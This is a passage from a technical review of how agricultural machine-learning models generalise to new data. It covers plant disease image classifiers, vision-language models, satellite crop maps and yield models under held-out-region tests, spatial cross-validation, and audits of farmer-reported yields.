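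Random guessing among four classes would be right 25% of the time, and the PlantVillage model did worse than that on vineyard leaves. In the bottom row, the model trained on field photographs barely beat guessing on clean pictures of the same diseases. It should have done well on them if field photographs were simply harder, so each model learned something specific to its own collection.

Canoski and colleagues also found that models trained on PlantVillage scored 99.75% to 100% on three other collections of grape leaves. These scores were not independent confirmation, because when the team searched for identical images, they found that one collection contained all 4,062 of PlantVillage's grape pictures and the other two also shared pictures with PlantVillage. A developer could unknowingly test a model on copies of its training data by using a differently named dataset.

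These experiments keep the disease names, the network and the training procedure the same, so the change of photographs must cause the drop in performance. It is harder to tell which feature of the photographs matters, because background, light, camera angle, plant variety and stage of disease all change together. Sometimes the labels change too. In a second experiment, Canoski and colleagues trained a model to draw boxes around patches of mildew. Its score fell from 0.76 (1 is perfect) on its own collection to 0.002 on another, but the people who labelled the two collections followed different rules for drawing boxes.

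The figure of 28.57% describes a network trained only on PlantVillage and does not measure how often farmers get a wrong diagnosis. The mix of diseases in a test set may differ from the mix that farmers photograph (label shift). Companies may also train on their users' pictures, and a commercial app could be much better than this network or, on crops it has no examples of, worse. A farmer can retake a blurred photograph or ask a neighbour, and a wrong diagnosis costs her money only if it changes what she does.

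### What field photographs recover

Training on field photographs recovers a good part of the loss. According to *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026), single networks trained on PlantDoc typically score 60% to 75% on it, compared with the 29% that Ho-Lam and Nguyen got by training on PlantVillage. PlantDoc has only about 2,300 training pictures, or roughly 80 for each of its 28 classes. Pretraining on other farm images helps a little. *A100* (2026) reports 64.89% on PlantDoc after pretraining on farm images and 60.59% after pretraining on general-purpose images, while the same design reaches 99.96% on PlantVillage.

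Mooraj and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of training sets. They merged public collections into 111,307 photographs covering 65 crop-disease combinations, marked each one as a laboratory or field photograph, and drew a more balanced subset of 28,482. They then trained each model on laboratory photographs only, on field photographs only, and on both. The table gives macro-F1 scores on field photographs, on a scale of 0 to 100. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny are conventional image networks, CLIP is a model pretrained to match pictures with captions, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and writes an answer.

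| Training photographs | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory only | 4.3 | 6.3 | 11.0 | 24.6 |
| Laboratory and field | 69.9 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 78.4 |
| Field only | 73.2 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 73.8 |

The top row overstates the damage from laboratory backgrounds because some diseases occur only in the field collections, and a model cannot name a disease it was not trained on. Mooraj and colleagues therefore also tested 12 classes with similar numbers of laboratory and field pictures. On these, the models scored 0.93 to 0.94 on laboratory pictures and 0.79 to 0.82 on field pictures, a gap of 11 to 15 points. Field scores were lower, at 0.72 to 0.77, on eight classes dominated by laboratory pictures. The test had at most 23 field pictures per class, so the scores for single classes are rough.

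For three of the four models, adding laboratory pictures to the field pictures lowered the field score by two to four points. The paper does not establish why, but one known problem with mixed collections is that some classes may have pictures from only one setting. In 2018 Konstantinos Ferentinos extended PlantVillage to 58 classes and reported 99.53% accuracy. Noyan found that 18 of those classes had only field photographs, 28 had only laboratory photographs and 12 had both.

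A model can easily tell a field background from a laboratory one, and in that collection a field background rules out 28 of the 58 classes, whatever the disease looks like. This shortcut raises the test score because the test set has the same pattern. On a farm, every photograph has a field background, so a model that learned the shortcut would tend to misidentify those 28 conditions. Field photographs remove the shortcut only if every class has them, preferably in similar proportions.

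Even then, "field" covers a lot of ground. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 220,000 field photographs in which models scored 98.2 to 99.5 when the training and test pictures came from the same field. Pictures from one field share the crop variety, the background, the camera and the way symptoms look, so the shortcut problem returns with a muddier background. The grape study found that ten networks scored between 96% and 98% on one set of vineyard photographs, mostly of single, fully visible leaves, and no better than 90% on the more cluttered set in the table above. The field scores in *AgriPath* may also be too high for a new district, because its test pictures come from the same collections as its training pictures. (Satellite models have the same difficulty, and their developers deal with it by holding out whole regions.)

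The remedy in *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis* is to add a few labelled photographs from the place where people will use the model. Noyan would start earlier, controlling or randomising the conditions when people take the pictures so that every disease appears in sun and shade, on every background and from every camera. This is easier to plan in advance than to fix later. Hilal, Sofi and Goel (2026), in *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets*, find that large field collections are still scarce and that their classes are often very unequal in size. They suggest combining photographs with data on temperature, humidity and leaf wetness, which affect whether a disease can develop.

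### Whether large vision-language models close the gap

Models pretrained on huge numbers of web pictures and captions should depend less on the peculiarities of one collection. Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues (2025) tested this on potatoes in *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis*. They trained seven networks on 2,152 PlantVillage pictures of healthy leaves, early blight and late blight, then evaluated them on 945 field photographs from Africa, Peru, the internet and a diagnosis app. The best conventional network had a macro-F1 of 33.7, about what random guessing would give on this test set, and the best transformer, a newer network design, reached 61.4. CLIP, which was pretrained on web pictures and captions, reached 66.3 without any training on plant diseases, by picking the written description (such as "concentric brown spots") that best matched each picture.

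So a model with no PlantVillage training beat every model trained on PlantVillage. But its score of 66.3 is low for a choice among three answers, and it depends on the descriptions that Benabbas and colleagues wrote.

Results are similar for models that answer in free text. Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, tested eight models with downloadable weights. The best scored 54.9% on multiple-choice questions. No model scored above 35.6% when asked an open question about what was wrong with the plant, as a farmer would ask. When the correct disease was missing from a list of plausible ones, most models chose a wrong disease more often than "None of the above".

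A small conventional network trained on ten labelled pictures per class beat them all, with 77.3%. Some of its lead could come from capture bias, because its training pictures came from the same datasets as the test pictures, and eight background pixels were enough for 49.0% on PlantVillage. The result may therefore overstate the benefit of collecting a few labels.

In a follow-up by the same group, *Vision-language models see more about agriculture than they report*, Ranario, Smith and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal output of a model's image component. For diseases it reached a macro-F1 of 0.68 with Gemma-4-31B, as good as a strong model built only for images. They conclude that the image component already separates the diseases and that the loss occurs later, when the model turns this into words. That may well be right, since Mooraj and colleagues found that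 training only the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave almost the same result as training more of the model, 89.9 against 90.5 on laboratory and field pictures together. But the same doubt applies here, because the simple classifier learned from the same datasets it was tested on and could have been separating cameras and backgrounds as well as diseases. Giving Gemma written notes on its past mistakes added at most 3.1 points.

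Closed models have also done poorly without special training. In *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 0.444 on identifying the disease. It could describe yellow spots or dead leaf margins but often failed to diagnose the disease from them. In *BananaVLM*, Jena and Arjunan (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine classes of banana leaf. It got about 42% of one set right and 20% of a second, separately collected set. An older open model that they trained on about 9,000 banana photographs got 92.2% and 83.3%. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the exact label, which favours a model trained to give short labels, so the real difference may be smaller. Newer general models may also do better than these.

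The drop from 92.2% to 83.3% is still the best result here for a model tested on new photographs. Specialised training does not always transfer as well. In *AgroGround*, Alshehhi, Han and Anwer (2026) raised a model's accuracy on a four-option test from 51.7% to 72.7% by training it on hundreds of thousands of examples with automatically drawn boxes. Most of the gain in naming diseases did not carry over to source datasets that were left out of the training entirely.

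Alshehhi and colleagues also asked a plant pathologist to check 159 of their test photographs that were labelled with a specific problem. The pathologist could see the labelled problem in only 81.8% of them. In the rest, either the label was wrong or the photograph did not show enough to tell. A farmer who sends a photograph that doesn't show enough needs a second photograph or a visit more than a better model.

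## Tests of crop maps and yield models in new places

The same satellites photograph every country, so a developer can train a crop map or yield model where records are plentiful and run it where there are almost none. A held-out-region test measures how well this works. The developer trains the model on every region but one, scores it on the region left out, and repeats this for each region. A random split leaves no region out, so its score doesn't measure how well the model works in a new place.

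Each test suits a different user. An agriculture ministry with a well-spread survey of its own country needs to know how accurate the map is between the surveyed fields, and a random split gives a fair idea of that. A relief agency that wants estimates for a country with no surveyed fields needs the held-out-region test.

### Maize yields in five African countries

Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, ran both tests on 6,404 maize yields recorded in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania between 2017 and 2022. The study examined Earth-observation foundation models, which are large models pretrained on unlabelled satellite images and then adapted to tasks such as crop mapping. A common hope is that these models might capture features of crops that hold in any country, because they learn from so many images.

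Adjei compared three kinds of input for predicting yield: ordinary measurements (colour bands, greenness indices and rainfall), the output of Prithvi-EO-1.0, a foundation model from NASA and IBM, and the output of a general image model pretrained on everyday photographs. Adjei tested each input with three standard prediction methods. Under a random split, all nine combinations had an R² between 0.17 and 0.30. With one country held out, R² fell to between −0.09 and −0.03, slightly worse than predicting the overall average yield for every field.

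The study also included a naive baseline, which looks at no images and predicts, for every field in the held-out country, the average yield of the other four. Its scores show how far apart the countries are. (The fourth column follows from the two before it.)

| Held-out country | Fields | Average yield (t/ha) | Average of the other four (t/ha) | R² of the naive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 1,396 | 3.28 | 2.63 | −0.17 |
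| Malawi | 1,552 | 1.92 | 3.04 | −0.68 |
| Nigeria | 955 | 1.26 | 3.03 | −2.12 |
| Rwanda | 1,138 | 3.99 | 2.50 | −0.63 |
| Tanzania | 1,363 | 3.26 | 2.64 | −0.14 |

The trained models did a little better than the baseline, whose R² works out at about −0.14 pooled over all five countries, so the images and rainfall carried some information across borders. When Adjei scored each country separately and averaged the results, R² was lower, between −0.47 and −0.63 for the nine combinations.

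The figures in the table are also a reason to distrust the random-split scores. Differences between the five national averages account for about 27% of the variation in yield, so a model that simply predicted the national average for every field would have an R² of about 0.27, close to the 0.30 of the best of the nine combinations. Rwandan hills and Malawian plains look different from space, so the models may have learned to recognise the country and little else about maize yields.

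Adjei concludes that the main obstacle is label shift, meaning that the general level of yields differs between countries, and that a better image model would not remove it. The results fit this conclusion, since Nigeria and Rwanda, whose yields differ most from the rest, were the hardest to predict. But R² does not distinguish a model that gets only the level wrong from one that gets everything wrong. A model might rank Rwandan fields correctly but predict yields 1.5 tonnes too low for all of them, and an official who knows the national average could correct that by adding the difference to each prediction.

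The study has several limitations. Nigeria's 955 labels are district production statistics attached to the centre of each district, because almost no field-level records with coordinates existed. Leaving Nigeria out did not help, as R² with ordinary measurements was then between −0.14 and −0.28. Prithvi is designed for a series of images through the season, but Adjei deliberately gave it a single composite of the whole season, so the result is weak evidence of how the model performs when used as intended. The images also covered everything within 500 metres of a field's centre, roughly 79 hectares, so they reflect the surrounding area more than a smallholder's plot.

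Adjei's text also overstates the largest fall in R², giving it as 0.384 for ordinary measurements with one of the three methods. The result tables give that combination an R² of 0.191 under the random split and −0.093 with a country held out, a fall of 0.284. The nine falls in the tables range from 0.21 to 0.36.

### Telling crops apart abroad

Crop maps usually lose less accuracy than yield models when they are used in new places. In *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World*, Butsko, Van Tricht and colleagues (2025) tested a small foundation model called Presto for WorldCereal, a global crop-mapping service that the European Space Agency funds. They trained Presto further on WorldCereal's labels and scored it on a random split, on held-out countries and on a held-out year. The table gives the F1 scores.

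| Task | Random split | Held-out countries | Held-out year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland or not | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Which of eight crop classes | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The columns are based on different test fields, so a gap of a few points between them means little. The different fields probably explain why the cropland model did better on an unseen year than on a random split, but the fall from 0.81 to 0.65 is too large to explain that way. In the held-out countries, Presto still beat a conventional model without pretraining, which scored 0.56 on crop types.

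Average scores don't show most of the risk for African users. The cropland score was 0.91 in Argentina and 0.87 in Nigeria but 0.44 in Tanzania. The crop-type score was 0.75 in Brazil, 0.44 in Mozambique and 0.38 in Morocco, although the Mozambique score is based on only about 400 samples and the Morocco score on about 200.

A larger foundation model did much worse when transferred over a longer distance. For every ten-metre square of land in each year since 2017, AlphaEarth supplies an embedding, a list of 64 numbers that summarises a year of satellite and climate records. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (Goyal, Sar and colleagues, 2026) tested simple classifiers trained on these embeddings in five US counties, each time leaving one county out of training and testing on it. The average macro-F1 was 0.83, against 0.36 to 0.45 for simpler inputs such as colour bands or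 a few measures of how greenness changes over the season.

A test on Indian smallholdings, mostly in Uttar Pradesh, used classifiers trained on US fields to distinguish maize, rice and wheat. The AlphaEarth classifier's score fell from 0.98 in the United States to 0.16 in India, and in one run it labelled 96% of the Indian fields as maize. A classifier that used only four measures of greenness scored 0.47 in India, which is still poor but about three times as high.

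The 0.98 was too high. Almost all the rice fields in the US sample were in one county in Mississippi and almost all the wheat fields were in one county in Kansas, so a classifier given each field's county instead of images scored 0.71 on a random split.

AlphaEarth's embeddings also represented the Indian fields poorly. Farmers in India sowed the 2021 winter crop in late 2020, so the embedding for calendar year 2021 covers only the second half of the season and the months after harvest. Goyal and colleagues averaged each embedding over a 2.56-hectare square, about 17 times the area of the median Indian field.

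The same problem with dates affects a comparison in *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification*, which tested how well models transfer between eight countries. Nearly all of them transferred well between neighbours. AlphaEarth embeddings trained on French fields, for example, classified 97% of Belgian fields correctly. When the training fields were in the United States and the test fields in Australia, AlphaEarth's accuracy was 46%, compared with 87% for a purpose-built network with about a million parameters. That network received images every five days, and the researchers had shifted its calendar by six months for the southern hemisphere. AlphaEarth's yearly summary starts in January everywhere, which is the middle of the Australian summer season. Dates are probably not the whole explanation, because results were mixed between France and the United States, where the calendars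 match. With training in the United States and testing in France, AlphaEarth's accuracy was 62% and the small network's was 87%. In the other direction AlphaEarth did better (80% against 73%), until training on artificially shifted and stretched seasons brought the network level.

None of the eight countries is in Africa. The researchers discarded the outer 30 metres of every field to keep the labels clean, which excluded any field less than 60 metres across. The average field in the Telangana rice study would have been too small to include.

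### Images from the wrong season

Kolluru and colleagues separated the effect of dates from the effect of place. They used a released 600-million-parameter version of Prithvi-EO-2.0 for crop mapping. Its developers had trained it on about 5,000 labelled US image samples to sort land into 13 classes from three images taken on different dates. Kolluru and colleagues ran it unchanged on 37 areas in 12 countries and compared the results with existing regional crop maps, which also contain errors.

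| Region | Areas | Average accuracy | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| South America | 7 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Canada | 9 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Europe | 9 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Accuracy varied widely within regions, from 0.84 around Kearney, Nebraska, to 0.24 around Ravenna, Italy. The low macro-F1 scores mean that the model often missed the less common crops, even where overall accuracy was respectable.

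For eight areas, the team then made two maps of the same place in the same year, one from images taken during the local growing season and the other from images that partly or wholly missed it. Each table cell gives the in-season figure, then the off-season one. Confidence is the probability the model gives to the class it chooses, averaged over the area.

| Area | Accuracy | Confidence | Dropout entropy |
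|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, US | 0.84 → 0.36 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| Urbana, US | 0.76 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.57 | 0.68 → 1.24 |
| Wichita Falls, US | 0.69 → 0.56 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 1.05 → 1.12 |
| Dimmitt, US | 0.46 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 1.26 → 1.36 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 0.69 → 0.43 | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.77 → 1.09 |
| Comana, Romania | 0.43 → 0.19 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 1.10 → 1.17 |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 0.56 → 0.53 | 0.59 → 0.56 | 1.14 → 1.32 |
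| Rainy River, Canada | 0.64 → 0.48 | 0.67 → 0.61 | 0.90 → 1.21 |

In season at Kearney, the model's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly. Off season, its accuracy fell to about a third, but its confidence was still 76%. It assigned 39% of the area to the class "other" with an average confidence of 77%, and nearly all of those pixels were wrong. Across the eight off-season maps, pixels misclassified with at least 50% confidence covered 12% to 51% of the land.

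Expected calibration error, the usual summary of such mismatches, groups predictions by confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share of predictions that were right, and averages the gaps. It rose from 0.004 to 0.401 at Kearney and also rose at every other site except Thizy, where the off-season images were only slightly mistimed.

Off season, the model kept 66% to 93% of its in-season F1 score on land-cover classes such as water and towns, but only 12% to 19% on crops. Lakes look similar in any month, whereas crops differ mainly in when they turn green and ripen. Someone checking the off-season map against familiar landmarks could easily miss the failure, because most landmarks would be in the right place.

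The last column of the table comes from Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not depend on a few of them. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. Kolluru and colleagues left it on, ran each image through the model 20 times with different units off, and averaged the probabilities. They summarised these averages as entropy, which is zero when all the probability falls on one class, 0.69 when it splits evenly between two, and 2.56 when it spreads evenly over all 13.

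Entropy rose off season at all eight sites, and Kolluru and colleagues recommend that users rely on it, or on several models run side by side, instead of ordinary confidence. Their figures support this less well than it seems. Ordinary confidence also fell off season at all eight sites, though often by very little. A user in a new country also has only one map, with no in-season map to compare it with, and so needs a cut-off. A cut-off that flags maps with entropy above 1.07 would flag seven of the eight off-season maps, all but Kearney, and three of the in-season ones. Flagging maps with average confidence below 0.65 would pick out exactly the same maps. Both cut-offs were fitted to these 16 maps, so they would probably do worse on new ones.

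The likely reason is that the 20 runs hardly differed. The released model has dropout only in its final part, and each run agreed with the ordinary map on at least 98% of pixels. The entropy therefore mostly reflects the spread of the model's ordinary probabilities, which users already have. Kolluru and colleagues describe the entropy as a lower bound on the model's real uncertainty.

They also argue that much of the decline from the United States to Europe comes from timing, which a user can fix, and less of it from geography. The paired maps show that bad dates can ruin a map, but not that they explain the European scores, because the model reached only 0.43 at Comana with images from the right season. Accuracy was highest when the three images were 45 to 90 days apart, and about 0.11 lower when they were less than 30 days apart. The need for widely spaced images is a problem for early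 warning, since a map made in June cannot use an image from August.

Merging the classes that the model most often confused raised accuracy by an average of 8.4 points, but merging classes can never lower accuracy. One merger also combined alfalfa with fallow land, so the new map does not distinguish some planted fields from empty ones.

### How many local labels a model needs

Published advice on how many local labels are needed to restore accuracy differs by a factor of nearly a hundred. Kolluru and colleagues, citing *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025), give a typical figure of roughly 3,000 labelled samples per class in the new region. Goyal and colleagues recommend a few tens of fields per crop.

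Long and colleagues trained a model from scratch to map three classes (maize, soybeans and everything else) over one satellite scene in the US Corn Belt, about 185 by 170 km. They found that about 3,000 samples per class, each a single pixel, were enough for the model to pass 90% accuracy.

Adapting an existing model with fewer local samples gave less accurate results than training a new model on more of them. In the hardest test, a US model classified 74.8% of samples correctly in Serbia. Training it further on local samples, chosen from a pool of about 4,000, raised that to 76.1%, while a new model trained on 9,000 Serbian samples reached 85.5%. Even that accuracy is an imperfect guide to the quality of the new model's map, which badly underestimated the area of cropland and broke fields into fragments.

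Goyal and colleagues tested how well a few labels work with better inputs. They labelled 5, 20 or 50 Indian fields for each of the three crops. The table gives the macro-F1 on the remaining fields.

| Indian fields labelled per crop | AlphaEarth, US and Indian labels | AlphaEarth, Indian labels only | AlphaEarth plus simple measures, Indian labels only | Colour bands, Indian labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
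| 5 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Adding the American data made the classifier worse. Across all the inputs, transfer directions and label counts tested, training on local fields alone did at least as well as training on local and foreign fields together in 27 of 30 comparisons, probably because the foreign examples outweigh a few dozen local ones. With 50 fields per crop, AlphaEarth and the simple measures together scored 0.83. Training on about four-fifths of the available Indian fields gave 0.91, so 150 well-chosen fields were enough for most of that performance.

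Tens of fields per crop can be enough to produce a usable map of a few common crops from ready-made embeddings, but passing 90% from raw images over a large region may take thousands of samples. Finding even tens of fields can take many visits. Rice grew on 3.3% of the Indian fields, so a team visiting fields at random would need to see about 1,500 to find 50 of rice. For coriander, at 0.4%, it would need to see about 12,500. Going straight to known coriander growers would reduce travel but produce a skewed sample.

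Reusing last year's labels would spread the cost of collecting them, but it works only if the labels mean the same thing each year. Lisaius, Keshav and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal*, tested reuse between years in an area where more than 90% of the labelled fields were smaller than two hectares. In one transfer between years, embeddings from the TESSERA model gave 28% higher accuracy than the next best input. However, 78% of groundnut fields were recorded as sharing the plot with another crop in 2018, none in 2019 and 11% in 2021. Farmers are unlikely to have changed their habits that fast, and Lisaius and colleagues suspect that the survey teams worked differently. A model can therefore fail a test on a new season because of changes in survey methods as well as changes in the season itself.

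### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Ecologists have argued for years about how to test maps, and crop mappers now have the same argument. Random splits are a problem because they test a model on close neighbours of its training data. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, tested a model of forest biomass in central Africa. It seemed to explain more than half of the variation on a random split, but almost none when they kept the test plots well away from the training plots.

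Their remedy is spatial cross-validation, which holds out whole blocks of land for testing or excludes training data from a buffer around each test point. A held-out country is a very large block. Adjei wants the held-out-country test, or at least a test by blocks, to become the default for operational yield models.

In 2021 Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues published *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. According to the 2023 review *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice*, they found that random splits overestimated a map's accuracy when the samples were clustered, but some spatial methods severely underestimated it.

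Spatial tests can be too pessimistic because they measure predictions at greater distances than the map requires. Suppose a survey has spread its fields so evenly that no point in the country is more than 5 km from one of them. A test that removes all training fields within 50 km of each test field measures how well the model predicts at least 50 km from its nearest example, which it never has to do on that map. According to *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026), later simulations confirmed that spatial methods are too pessimistic unless the samples are strongly clustered. Many farm surveys are strongly clustered because enumerators visit villages. For a survey of 50 fields in each of 20 villages, a spatial test gives a more realistic estimate of accuracy than a random one.

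Wadoux and colleagues prefer to avoid the choice by checking the finished map at a probability sample of places, drawn so that every place on the map has a known chance of selection. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a set of guidelines for map-makers, explains that this method is valid because the draw is random, so it needs no assumptions about the model. The guidelines recommend a stratified version, which draws separately within each class of the map.

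The tester then has to weight the results by area. Suppose a map marks 10% of a district as cropland. A team checks 100 random points in the mapped cropland and 100 in the rest, and finds the map right at 70 of the first group and 95 of the second. The plain average is 82.5%, but the mapped cropland is a tenth of the area, so the map's overall accuracy is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 95%, or 92.5%. The 70% is more useful to anyone who uses the map to find farms, because it estimates how much of the mapped cropland is really cropland.

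A random sample of points on a map can be drawn even in a country such as Kenya, which has no complete list of farms. The sample measures accuracy by area, however, and a large estate gets more points than a smallholding, so a map could be right for most of the land but wrong for most farmers. Surveyors also have to reach the points, some of which are hard to get to.

A probability sample cannot show how a map or model will perform in a country where nobody has collected one. Wadoux and colleagues' objection concerns the accuracy of a map over an area that already has samples. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) distinguishes this from the accuracy of a model, for which its simulations favoured spatial methods. A ministry in Kenya, where 1,396 fields were surveyed, could fairly complain that Adjei's held-out-country score is too harsh for its purposes.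 A ministry in a sixth country would have no such grounds, because the data include none of its fields.

When a probability sample can't be obtained, the software described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) offers a compromise. It splits the data so that the distances between test and training points resemble those between the training points and the places the map must cover. This is sensible, but samples can mislead for reasons other than distance, such as parcel size in the Slovenian region that Zaytar and colleagues studied.

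### Area of applicability

A single accuracy score for a whole map also doesn't show where the map is inaccurate. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, discuss whether it is possible to assess the quality of such maps, both overall and at a given place. For individual places, they suggest marking out a model's area of applicability, the part of the map where conditions are close enough to the training data for the test score to hold.

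The index for each place on the map is the difference between its inputs and those of the most similar training example, divided by the average difference between training examples. Suppose a model has one input, seasonal rainfall, and three training fields that received 600, 700 and 800 mm. The fields differ from each other by 133 mm on average. A place with 750 mm is 50 mm from its nearest example, so its index is about 0.4. A place with 1,200 mm is 400 mm away, so its index is 3. With several inputs, the method puts them on a common scale and gives more weight to the ones the model relies on.

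The cut-off comes from measuring how far each training example lies from those in the other parts of the cross-validation. In the rainfall example, every field is 100 mm from its nearest neighbour, which gives an index of 0.75. The place with 750 mm of rain falls inside the area of applicability and the place with 1,200 mm far outside it, so a careful map-maker would leave the second place blank or shade it grey.

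The index requires no labels from the new place, so a developer can compute it for any country before anyone visits a field. Because it uses no labels, it detects only unfamiliar inputs. It would be low for the yellow maize leaves on the waterlogged plain, even though the diagnosis would be wrong.

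## Audits of the reference data

An audit tests reference data by measuring the same thing again with a better method, usually a slower and more expensive one. Some audits have found errors that mostly cancel out, while others have found errors bad enough to make a model learn the opposite of the truth.

### Three ways to measure a maize harvest

Survey teams usually measure a smallholder's yield by asking the farmer. Harvesting a small marked patch, known as a crop cut, costs more. Harvesting the whole plot is the most accurate method, but it takes so much labour that few surveys attempt it.

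Lobell, Azzari and colleagues (2018), in *Eyes in the Sky, Boots on the Ground*, compared farmers' estimates, sample harvests and whole-plot harvests of maize in eastern Uganda in 2016. Field teams marked out an 8-by-8-metre square on each of 463 plots, had a local monitor watch it until harvest, and then dried and weighed the grain. They also harvested all of the maize on 211 of the plots. The farmers' estimates come only from the other 252 plots, because bagging a whole harvest would probably have made them more accurate.

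| Method | Plots | Average yield (kg/ha) | Median yield (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's report | 252 | 1,826 | 784 |
| Crop cut | 463 | 728 | 595 |
| Whole-plot harvest | 211 | 676 | 511 |

The average yield reported by farmers was 2.5 times the average measured by crop cuts. The medians are much closer, so a small number of very high reported yields account for most of the gap. Eleven farmers reported more than 5 tonnes per hectare, and eight of them had plots smaller than 0.05 hectares.

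Small errors in reported harvests distort yield estimates most on tiny plots. Suppose a 0.05-hectare plot produces 35 kg of maize, or 700 kg per hectare. If the farmer remembers the harvest as one 100 kg sack, the survey records 2,000 kg per hectare. If a farmer with half a hectare and the same true yield rounds her 350 kg harvest up to four sacks, the survey records 800 kg per hectare.

An earlier paper from the same project, by Gourlay, Kilic and Lobell (2017), found that farmers persistently over-reported their harvests compared with crop cuts, especially in the smaller half of the plots. The error made small plots look more productive per hectare than large ones, a pattern that agricultural economists have discussed for nearly a century. The three researchers concluded on a World Bank blog that the pattern was a statistical artefact in their study area. This matters for policy because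 governments that believe small farms are more productive have a reason to redistribute land.

Dividing the farmers' reports by 2.5 would not fix the data, because the farmers did not all over-report by the same factor. The correlation between the reports and the crop cuts was only 0.04. Leaving out the reports above 5 tonnes raised it to 0.28, so the reports still explained less than a tenth of the variation in the crop cuts.

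In Bihar, by contrast, farmers tended to report too little. For *The Accuracy of Self-Reported Crop Yield Estimates*, Paliwal and Jain (2020) interviewed 115 wheat farmers within three weeks of harvest and compared their reports with satellite estimates for the same fields. On the 74 fields with usable data, 73% of farmers reported less than the satellite estimate, and the average shortfall was 568 kg per hectare. Paliwal and Jain suggest that some farmers left out grain they had used as payment, or hoped that a low figure would bring compensation. Farmers there also harvest all their fields at about the same time, so it may be hard to say how much came from one field.

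The researchers had told some of the farmers in detail how their answers would be used with satellite data and how accurate maps could help the region. This made no detectable difference, although the study was too small to rule out a slight one.

The "true" yields used to check farmers' reports were a weak benchmark, because they came from a satellite map with an R² of only 0.33 against crop cuts. Separate crop cuts on other farms in the area also suggest under-reporting, with an average of 2,713 kg per hectare against 2,082 in the reports. The finding that farmers with higher yields under-reported more is less secure. For every extra 1,000 kg per hectare on the satellite map, the shortfall grew by 741 kg, so reported yields rose by only about 259 kg. Reports that barely tracked real yields would produce this result even if no farmer understated yields on purpose.

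### How a model inherits the error

Paliwal and Jain then used the 74 reports to train a model that estimates yield from the greenness of fields on five dates. On 64 other fields with crop cuts, the model's R² was 0.05.

The model trained on farmers' reports also got the effect of sowing date backwards, estimating higher yields for late-sown fields. Wheat sown late in Bihar fills its grain in hotter weather and yields less, and a model trained on crop cuts reproduced this relationship. One likely reason for the error is that farmers who sowed early had the best harvests and understated them most, so the training data paired early sowing with mediocre yields. An advisory service that used the faulty model to choose planting dates would tell farmers to sow late.

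*Field Data Collection Methods Strongly Affect Satellite-Based Crop Yield Estimation* compared full harvests of 196 maize fields in Ethiopia with seven cheaper ways of measuring their yield. Models trained on crop cuts were about as accurate as models trained on the full harvests. When models were trained on farmers' estimates, the satellite images added almost nothing.

Errors can spread further when analysts treat a model's predictions as data. *Geospatial Impact Assessment of DSM in Ethiopia* used satellite-based yield predictions to evaluate a government scheme for selling seed directly to farmers. It found a small positive effect on maize yields that was not statistically significant, and it warns that predicted yields can make a programme's effect look too small and the estimate too precise. Predictions that shift towards the average shrink any real difference between participants and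 other farmers. However, Lobell and colleagues got very similar estimates of how yields respond to inputs such as fertiliser from satellite predictions, crop cuts and whole-plot harvests, so the bias is not inevitable.

### Plot size and location

Yield is harvest divided by area, so a farmer who weighs every cob but believes her 0.08-hectare plot is 0.1 hectares will calculate a yield 20% too low. Lobell and colleagues note that earlier research found severe, systematic errors in farmers' estimates of plot size. In Uganda, enumerators walked around each plot with a GPS device, and the team used that area for all three methods. The gap between farmers' reports and crop cuts therefore comes from the harvest figures alone.

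Satellite models also need precise plot locations. A square plot of 0.05 hectares is about 22 metres on a side. If its recorded outline is 5 metres too far east, 22% of the area inside the outline belongs to a neighbour. The same error on a square plot of 0.5 hectares affects 7%. In Bihar, Paliwal and Jain dropped 14 of the 115 fields because the GPS points did not clearly fall within one field.

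In Uganda, satellite measurements generally matched yields better when the researchers left out the smallest plots. In images taken a day apart, the same greenness index matched yields no better with one-metre pixels than with Sentinel-2's ten-metre pixels, although Lobell and colleagues caution that this may be specific to the site and season.

### Eleven maps of the same cropland

People usually audit a crop map by looking closely at a random sample of points. Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues (2023), in *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, checked 11 public maps in eight countries this way. At least two trained people labelled each point from satellite images taken through the growing season, without knowing what any map showed there.

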